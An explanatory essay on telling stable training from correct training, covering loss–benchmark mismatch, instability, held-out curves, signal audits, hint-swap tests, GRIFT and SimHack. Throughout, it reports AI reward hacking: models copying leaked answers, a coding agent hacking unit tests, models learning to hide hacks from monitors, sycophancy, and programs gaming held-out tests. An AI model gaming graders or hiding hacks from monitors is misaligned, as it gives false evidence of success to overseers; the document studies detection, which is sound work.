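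These small models would have scored close to chance on some of the harder tasks, including math and programming, so Qin and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. That is itself a kind of loss, so its close relationship with validation loss is less surprising. But they also found a single curve for average accuracy on five other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence.

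All of these models were trained on the same source of text, which seems to matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across model sizes, architectures and training settings as long as the pre-training data stay the same.

The relationship between loss and task performance is less reliable elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal pre-training loss tend to perform equally well, even if they differ in size.

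The choice of validation text can also change which models do better at the same validation loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code.

Yandex ran into this problem when it ranked experimental models by validation loss and by average benchmark score to choose training settings for a large language model (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). The two rankings agreed only 42% when the validation text came from held-out training documents, but 87% to 94% with specially selected texts. The 94% was for code texts, and it partly reflects the selection, because Yandex had picked those texts for their agreement with programming benchmarks. Changing the validation text raised the predicted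 best learning rate from 0.00051 to about 0.00082.

Average loss over all tokens can hide the differences that matter for a task. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a validation set involve arithmetic, and one model's loss on them is 0.5 nats lower than another's. If the models are otherwise equal, their average losses differ by only 0.005 nats. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a common forecasting method assumes the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task.

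Small differences in loss are also hard to interpret. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared ways of altering the training text for a 150-million-parameter model. All of them beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but the ranking by loss didn't match the ranking by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of average accuracy. So although loss can distinguish a tiny model from a much larger one, it may not show which of two similar models is better.

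Later training makes it even harder to predict a model's performance from its loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pre-trained five groups of models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss did not give the best performance after fine-tuning. One group of 1-billion-parameter models had its lowest loss at a weight decay of 0.1 but did best on the tasks at 0.3. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) also shows that a model with lower loss can perform worse when it gets several attempts at each problem and only the best one counts.

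Other measurements from pre-training may work better. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model to test predictions of which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. Its new indicators cut the error rate by more than half. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 training collections in which likelihood-based measures from very small runs made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable.

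Even a perfect prediction of benchmark scores would not confirm that a model has learned the intended objective, because benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do. A model that knows the right answer can still flatter a user who has the wrong one, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations. Falling loss is also a credible predictor of task performance only because researchers measured that performance separately and compared the two. Mean reward in reinforcement learning has been a less reliable predictor. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

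### What instability reveals

Unstable curves are good evidence of certain faults, the simplest being a step size that is too large. If the loss is $\tfrac{h}{2}(x - x^*)^2$, each gradient step of size $\gamma$ multiplies the distance from the minimum $x^*$ by $1 - \gamma h$. With $h = 1$ and $\gamma = 2.1$, this factor is −1.1, so the parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and lands 10% further away each time. After 50 steps it is about 117 times as far away as at the start. This happens whether $x^*$ is the correct value or the result of faulty labels, so the instability does not help detect faulty labels.

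Reinforcement learning can also become unstable if the model learns from outdated completions. To save time, some programs write completions with an older copy of the model and replace that copy only every $k$ steps. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, describe the mean reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. In their model, training is unstable when

$$K\eta k > 1 - \mu$$

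where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the share of each update that carries over into the next and $K$ measures how strongly training pulls the reward toward its resting value. If $K\eta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the program has to replace the old copy at least every 10 steps. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed the threshold in a simplified problem that meets their assumptions exactly, but they haven't yet tested it in a large network.

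Numerical errors can show up as spikes or sudden failures. One common 16-bit format can hold numbers only up to 65,504. If a value inside the network exceeds this, it becomes infinite, and the loss may become NaN ("not a number"). Defective processors and random noise in the training data also sometimes disturb the loss, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Zhang, Garg and colleagues.

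Entropy curves can show a loss of output diversity that the reward curve doesn't. In one of Verma's runs with a search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30. When entropy collapses and then rises sharply, the guide recommends also checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses. Low entropy isn't always a fault, because a model that has mastered a task may rightly give nearly the same answer every time.

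An unstable curve doesn't show what caused the instability. In Yandex's baseline run, values inside the network grew rapidly and then the loss spiked. The team first suspected that the learning rate was too high. They reproduced the problem in a model with fewer layers, where testing remedies took less compute, and found a way to train the full model stably at the learning rate their scaling laws had predicted. Spikes like this one can also occur when the objective is sound.

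### Flat curves without learning

A curve can be stable because the model has stopped learning. In GRPO, for example, a prompt provides no learning signal when all its completions get the same reward.

With a pass/fail grader and $G$ independent completions per prompt, the chance of this is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

where $q$ is the probability that a completion passes. For groups of eight, the chance is less than 1% when $q$ is 0.5, but about 92% when $q$ is either 0.01 or 0.99. At both extremes, most prompts provide no signal and the reward curve is nearly flat. The reward's height shows whether the grader is passing nearly everything or nearly nothing. It can't show whether the model has mastered the task, found a flaw in the grader or failed because the grader can't read its answers.

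When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma advises checking how much rewards vary within each group, the code that extracts answers, and the reward for correct formatting. If the reward is above zero but the model isn't solving more problems, the guide suggests asking whether the task is too hard for the model. Its chapters on software repair begin with a "catastrophic collapse," continue with several attempts to stabilize training, and arrive at one called "Stable but Not Learning."

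The learning-rate schedule can flatten a curve too. Many schedules reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end of a run, so the parameters barely move during the last steps even if the gradient is still large. The loss can therefore level off before the model has reached a minimum.

Ghosh and colleagues' formula for how the mean reward changes during training fit their runs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91. They still use separate diagnostics for reward hacking, groups with no useful differences in reward, loss of output diversity and unstable dynamics, because the reward curve alone isn't enough to tell these failures apart.

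### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a stable curve should change our confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of training runs have a sound signal and the rest have a flawed one. Curves are stable in 90% of the sound runs and 75% of the flawed ones. Each run then gets an independent test, which 95% of sound runs and 20% of flawed runs pass. Among 2,000 runs, we would expect the following numbers.

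| Result | Sound signal | Flawed signal | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| Stable curve | 1,260 | 450 | 74% |
| Unstable curve | 140 | 150 | 48% |
| Stable curve, passes the test | 1,197 | 90 | 93% |
| Stable curve, fails the test | 63 | 360 | 15% |

The 70% starting figure is an assumption about the developers' record before anyone looks at a curve. A stable curve raises this probability by only about 4 percentage points because flawed runs are nearly as likely to be stable as sound ones. It multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. If only 30% of flawed runs were stable, the same curve would raise the probability to 88%, and if 90% were stable, the probability would stay at 70%.

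An unstable curve is stronger evidence than a stable one because it is 2.5 times as common in flawed runs (25%) as in sound ones (10%). That ratio would be lower for a team whose sound runs often spike for harmless reasons.

Repeating a run with new seeds adds less evidence than it seems to, because every run uses the same signal, and a flaw that leaves one curve undisturbed will probably leave the others undisturbed too. If five stable runs were independent evidence, they would raise the probability from 70% to 85%. If every repeat of a stable run is certain to be stable, the probability stays at 74% after the first run, however many seeds the team tries.

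The increase from 74% to 93% depends mainly on the assumption that only 20% of flawed runs pass the test. It also depends on the assumption that flawed runs with stable curves are no more likely to pass than other flawed runs. And 93% is the probability that the signal is sound, not that the model learned the intended goal, since a model can learn the wrong goal from a sound signal, as the CoinRun agent did.

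A test that shares a weakness with the training signal would be much less informative. For instance, OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update relied on the same kind of user approval as the new reward. If 90% of flawed runs passed such a test instead of 20%, a pass would raise the probability that a run is not flawed only from 74% to 75%.

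## Measurements that distinguish stable training from correct training

A useful test is one that flawed runs usually fail, so it must use information that the training signal leaves out. The most familiar is a *held-out evaluation*, which scores saved copies of the model on a measure not used in training. Plotting that score against training reward, rather than time, shows whether the two improve together.

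### Held-out curves and the coupling ratio

Ghosh and colleagues turn this plot into a diagnostic for reward hacking. They fit a smooth curve to each score to estimate its starting value $R_0$ and its plateau $R_\infty$. They then convert the score into the share of its total rise completed so far:

$$u(t) = \frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0}$$

The plot follows the diagonal if both scores complete their rise at the same pace, and bends below it if training reward is further along in its rise.

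To see when the two scores part, they compare speeds. In their model, each score closes the gap to its plateau at a roughly constant rate $\lambda$, so $-\log(R_\infty - R(t))$ is a straight line with slope $\lambda$. They estimate this slope for both scores in a sliding window and take the *coupling ratio*:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\text{eval}}}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}|}$$

A ratio near 1 means the scores advance together, and a ratio near 0 means the held-out score has stalled while training reward keeps rising. If the rates are 0.004 per step for the held-out score and 0.01 for training reward, the ratio is 0.4. After 100 steps, training reward has completed 63% of its rise and the held-out score only 33%.

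Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, using groups of 4 or 16 completions per prompt. Gradient norms stayed bounded in every run. But with groups of 4, the coupling ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking. The larger groups moved the ratio closer to 1.

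These two models were probably not hacking. After training with groups of four, the DeepSeek model solved 40.3% of the problems in GSM-Plus, a different math benchmark, compared with 30.8% after training with groups of 16 and 25.6% before training. On seven other math benchmarks, its accuracy on a single attempt was never lower than before training.

The measurement was also weak. Each setting had two seeds and was evaluated only every 100 steps. The fits to the held-out scores of these two models had an $R^2$ of about 0.55 to 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues blame the poor fits on the small number of evaluations, but the coupling ratio relies on plateaus estimated from the same fits.

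The ratio can be misleading even with good data. It compares each score with its own plateau, so it doesn't reflect how high the plateaus are. If training reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90 while held-out accuracy rises from 20% to 25% at the same rate, the ratio is 1. It also requires both scores to level off, so it doesn't suit a score that rises and then falls, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Late in training, $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ approaches zero and the ratio fluctuates for purely numerical reasons. If the held-out score comes from the training grader, it shares that grader's errors.

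### Audits of the training signal

A held-out curve can reveal a problem without showing its cause. Developers can look for the cause by auditing the training signal. In the simplest audit, they record exactly what the grader receives, and someone reads a random sample.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 samples would probably have caught the error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward code, provided the readers knew that such exposure mattered. If a fault affects a share $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one of them is

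$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one episode with a rare fault, readers need roughly 3 divided by the share of episodes affected. If they recognize the fault only half the time, they need twice as many samples. Even if 100 sampled episodes contain no fault, the fault could still affect up to about 3% of all episodes, at 95% confidence.

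It helps to sample where faults matter most. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests giving extra attention to influential parts of training like this. If a fault with an overall rate of 0.01% occurs only in the last 1% of episodes, its rate there is 1%, and about 300 random samples from that stretch give a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode.

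An auditor can find a slight preference in the grader's scores by taking stored outputs, changing a feature that shouldn't matter, and having the grader score both versions. Reading samples won't reveal such a preference. The auditor then computes the average difference in score and its standard error. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a style reward favored answers with creatures by 0.05. Suppose the auditor prepares 100 pairs of answers that differ only in the creature, and the differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is then 0.01, so an average difference of 0.05 would be five standard errors from zero.

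Redwood Research proposes the same kind of test for exposed reasoning. A program replaces the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode unchanged, and checks whether the score changes by more than the grader's normal randomness. Nobody has to read anything, so running 30,000 checks is practical. But these tests only cover features someone thought to change, and an edit may accidentally change something else, such as how naturally a sentence reads.

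The reverse test is to change something that should affect the score and see whether the score stays the same. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) applies it to automatic checks of computer games written by AI. The researchers made three variants of each of two games, changing what players saw but preserving the game's logic and the values it reported. The check results did not change. In one cleaning game, foam hid the object and the tool icons appeared as plain boxes, but the check only tested whether a cleanliness value changed. The checks remain valid for the functions they cover, and the researchers don't claim that they would miss every visual defect.

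Some faults lie in the calculation that turns the grader's scores into an update, and finding them requires comparing the code with a specification. Bajaj describes one such bug in Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library. The correction to the KL penalty's gradient needs a separate probability ratio for each token, but the code used the average over the whole sequence. Loss still fell, and the model appeared to improve on evaluations. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published method.

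### Tests that separate rival objectives

Even a correct training signal may not determine which objective a model learns, so developers also need to test the trained model in situations where the intended objective and the alternatives would lead to different behavior. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such test.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for reward hacking on reasoning tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They hid the correct answer to each math problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by copying the hint, and its written reasoning often looked plausible either way. Replacing the correct hint with a wrong one distinguishes the two strategies, because a model that copies the hint will then give the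 wrong answer.

| Hint in the prompt | Answer from solving the problem | Answer from copying the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The model trained on prompts with leaked answers scored 67.9% on test problems when the hints were correct. It answered only 5.7% of them correctly under both kinds of hint, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without the leaked answers. On programming problems with a similar leak, the model trained with the leak scored 81.9% when the leak was present, but only 16.2% of its solutions remained correct after the swap, compared with 36.5% for a model trained without the leak.

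The general procedure has four steps:

1. List other objectives that would have earned nearly the same reward in training.
2. For each rival, construct cases in which it predicts different behavior from the intended objective.
3. Confirm that the model is able to do the intended thing in those cases, since a failure could otherwise just reflect a lack of skill.
4. Estimate how often a model with the rival objective would pass by accident.

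A test needs more cases when a model with the wrong objective can often pass by accident. Suppose a model with the intended objective gets a misplaced coin 95% of the time, and a model that only runs to the right gets it 55% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds in favor of the intended objective by about 1.7. If the designers place the coin where a model running to the right would hit it only 5% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by 19, so two successes provide stronger evidence than ten in the original levels.

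The hint swap in step 3 may also lead a model that can solve a problem alone to defer to a wrong hint. Wang and colleagues' rule would then count its correct answer to the original prompt as reward hacking. A third version of the prompt, with no hint, would distinguish a model that was misled from one that never learned to solve the problem.

Testing several seeds guards against approving a training recipe because one run turned out well. If a recipe produces a bad model 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look good, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. When a team can do only one large run, good results from smaller runs can't replace testing the large model itself.

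The main weakness of testing for rival objectives is that people can only design cases to expose the rivals they have thought of. A model that recognizes a test might also behave differently in it. Broader investigations, such as audits for hidden objectives, don't need a specific rival in advance.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect reward hacking without knowing the loophole. Their method, GRIFT, starts with a saved copy of the model and its responses to a set of prompts. The idea is that copying an answer and working it out involve different internal calculations, which leave different traces in the gradient even if the text looks similar.

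1. For each response, the program computes how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that response more probable. These parameters sit in the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most.
2. It compresses the resulting gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and rescales it to length 1. This is the *gradient fingerprint*.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the fingerprints into two groups.
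4. An expert reads the 16 most typical responses in each group and decides which group shows reward hacking. A strong language model played the expert in these experiments, without being told the loophole.
5. Each response gets a score based on its distances to the centers of the two groups.

If $d^-$ is the squared distance to the center of the hacking group and $d^+$ the squared distance to the other center, the score is

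$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

A response halfway between the centers scores 0.5, and one closer to the hacking group scores higher.

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other detectors. CoT-Monitor uses a language model to read and judge the response. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately, because a model with a shortcut may be able to answer without the rest of its reasoning. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

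| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions with multiple-choice answers | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Programming with a leaked answer | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Math with a leaked answer, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

For math and programming, the hint swap supplied the correct labels. The logic questions contained no leak, but a model could guess among the options, and GPT-5 judged whether its reasoning supported the answer. The logic result is less certain because its labels come from a language model's judgment.

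GRIFT works only while the model produces both hacking and honest responses. On the math task, its F1 score fell to 0.16 at step 20, when hacking made up more than 90% of responses. K-means tends to split data into groups of comparable size, so it divided the hacking responses instead of separating them from the few honest ones. A model that hacks almost every time would therefore be harder for GRIFT to flag than one that hacks occasionally.

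The group labels can also mislead. At step 75 of the programming run, the expert model judged every example in the better group to be honest. The hint swap measured that group's honest share at 59%, compared with 10% in the other group. GRIFT had found a real difference, but treating the whole better group as honest would have kept many hacks. The evidence is also limited to models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the researchers planted the leaks in two of the three tasks.

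### Forecasting reward hacking before a run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before training, when reward hacking will take over. They define its *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the model's completions are hacks.

The experiments use programming problems with a deliberate loophole. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model can exploit. In one version, the model can write its own test function so that any program passes. A correct solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5 points, so the reward doesn't show which one the model produced.

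SimHack doesn't simulate the model's parameters. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step it draws completions from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form, if $S_t$ holds the probabilities and $B_t$ the outcomes drawn at step $t$, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

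where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, so that a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both from a few completed reference runs. To predict a new run, it needs that run's settings, the order of its prompts and samples from the untrained model.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict how a 4-billion-parameter model would train under eight recipes. The recipes differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of completions per prompt. The researchers simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with real runs. As a baseline, they estimated the typical onset from five real runs of the same recipe.

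| Prediction method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse than SimHack because onset varies so much from seed to seed. SimHack had the lower error for six recipes and the higher error for one. Both methods had zero error for the eighth, which had the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the completions and Deng and colleagues assign the final step to such runs. Excluding that recipe changes the comparison little, with average errors of 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile of onset, which matters more to a team that wants to stop before most runs go wrong.

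The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities also required about a million completions from the untrained larger model, but all eight recipes used the same set.

A model's initial hacking rate was a poor predictor of when hacking set in. Sampling more completions per prompt could bring hacking on sooner, because a larger sample is more likely to include a hack that training can then reinforce. If 1% of completions for a prompt are hacks, 16 completions include at least one hack 15% of the time, and 64 completions do so 47% of the time. Starting with easy prompts also led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because the hard prompts left for later produced few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

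Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four prompt orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before it began was slightly higher. These orders only delayed the hacking, so someone still had to stop the run in time.

SimHack also requires prompts from the same pool as the reference runs, and it depends on knowing the loophole. The reference runs need a label on every completion, and the researchers wrote detection rules for the two loopholes they studied. A hack that those rules miss would count as a correct solution or as "anything else," and the forecast would leave it out. SimHack can therefore help a team choose among recipes when the team knows about a weakness but can't remove it. A low forecast doesn't show that the environment has no other weaknesses.

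### When a check becomes a target

Each of these checks is also a proxy for the intended objective, so the argument against trusting the reward curve seems to apply to them too. It applies fully once developers use a check to train or select models, because the check then becomes part of the optimization and starts to lose its independence.

The best test score among several checkpoints can overstate that checkpoint's accuracy through chance alone. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and it keeps the one that scores best on a test of 500 questions. If the random errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint will average about 64% on that test and 60% on a fresh one.

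Repeated attempts weaken a test's evidence more if a flaw persists. In the previous section's example, 20% of flawed runs passed an independent test, so a pass raised the probability of a sound signal from 74% to 93%. Suppose the team changes a few settings and trains again whenever a run fails, up to ten times. If the attempts are independent and the flaw remains, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten passes. A pass then raises the probability of a sound signal only to 76%, even though no model was trained on the test.

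*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes this kind of pressure in a search process where language models write programs and a held-out test determines which ones are kept. Over time, the programs became tailored to the particular settings that the test measured. The written task description had also revealed some of those settings, which made the held-out test part of the target. When the researchers removed that information, they found failures on other settings. Rules against gaming didn't help much. One rule forbade hard-coding a certain value, but the winning program read the value at runtime and switched to code written for it.

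Using a check as a reward can make the check less reliable. Deng and colleagues cite evidence from Baker and colleagues that models trained against a monitor for hacking can learn to hide the hacking from it. Redwood Research raises a similar concern that rejecting models that visibly hack may favor models whose hacks are harder to see.

One option is to keep some measures out of training and selection. For example, Wang and colleagues further trained a model on responses that GRIFT rated as honest, then evaluated it with the hint swap. Its math accuracy under both hints rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after training on randomly selected correct answers. A better GRIFT score would have been much weaker evidence, because they had used GRIFT to choose the training data. The model still fell short of the 48.4% accuracy reached with clean training.

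A team can still act on the results of a measure it keeps out of training. If it finds a fault, it can repair the grader or the environment and then check the repair on new test cases. Each round of changes still makes the test somewhat less independent, so the team needs to keep some cases unused until its final decision.

Another option is to combine checks that have different flaws. If a flawed run has a 20% chance of passing each of two independent checks, it has a 4% chance of passing both. If both checks miss the same flawed runs, the chance stays at 20%. For example, functional tests for the AI-written games missed visual defects, while a judge that looked at frames about 3.5 seconds apart missed a boxer who crouched briefly between them. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* therefore recommends combining functional tests with observed play. Bajaj cites another case,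 in which an AI agent's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Teams can also test how much a conclusion depends on one imperfect measure. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes this for evaluations in which a program plays the part of a human user. The evaluators keep everything else fixed, replace one simulated user with a different one and compare the AI system with a baseline both times. Let $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ be the system's advantage over the baseline with each simulated user. If

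$$\text{sign}(\Delta m_1) \ne \text{sign}(\Delta m_2)$$

then the choice of simulated user decides which system looks better, and the evaluators have to report that. The same comparison works with two graders. Agreement doesn't prove that either one is accurate, because both may make the same mistake.

The remaining method is to examine the model's behavior directly. OpenAI had a monitoring model read a coding agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs during reinforcement learning. The agent's task was to make all unit tests pass, and it discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of the training environments. Both hacks produced large spikes in the monitor's results. Someone who reads transcripts can also notice a trick that no one thought to test for. OpenAI's staff came across the goblins this way.

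Reading a model's output can also miss faults. The CoT-Monitor in Wang and colleagues' programming experiment missed most of the hacks, even though it had access to the full response. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, some of the worst faults were invisible to anyone reading the code. One severe slowdown came from the way a program used the processor's registers, and one wrong result came from a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Finding such faults requires running the programs on settings that weren't used to select them.
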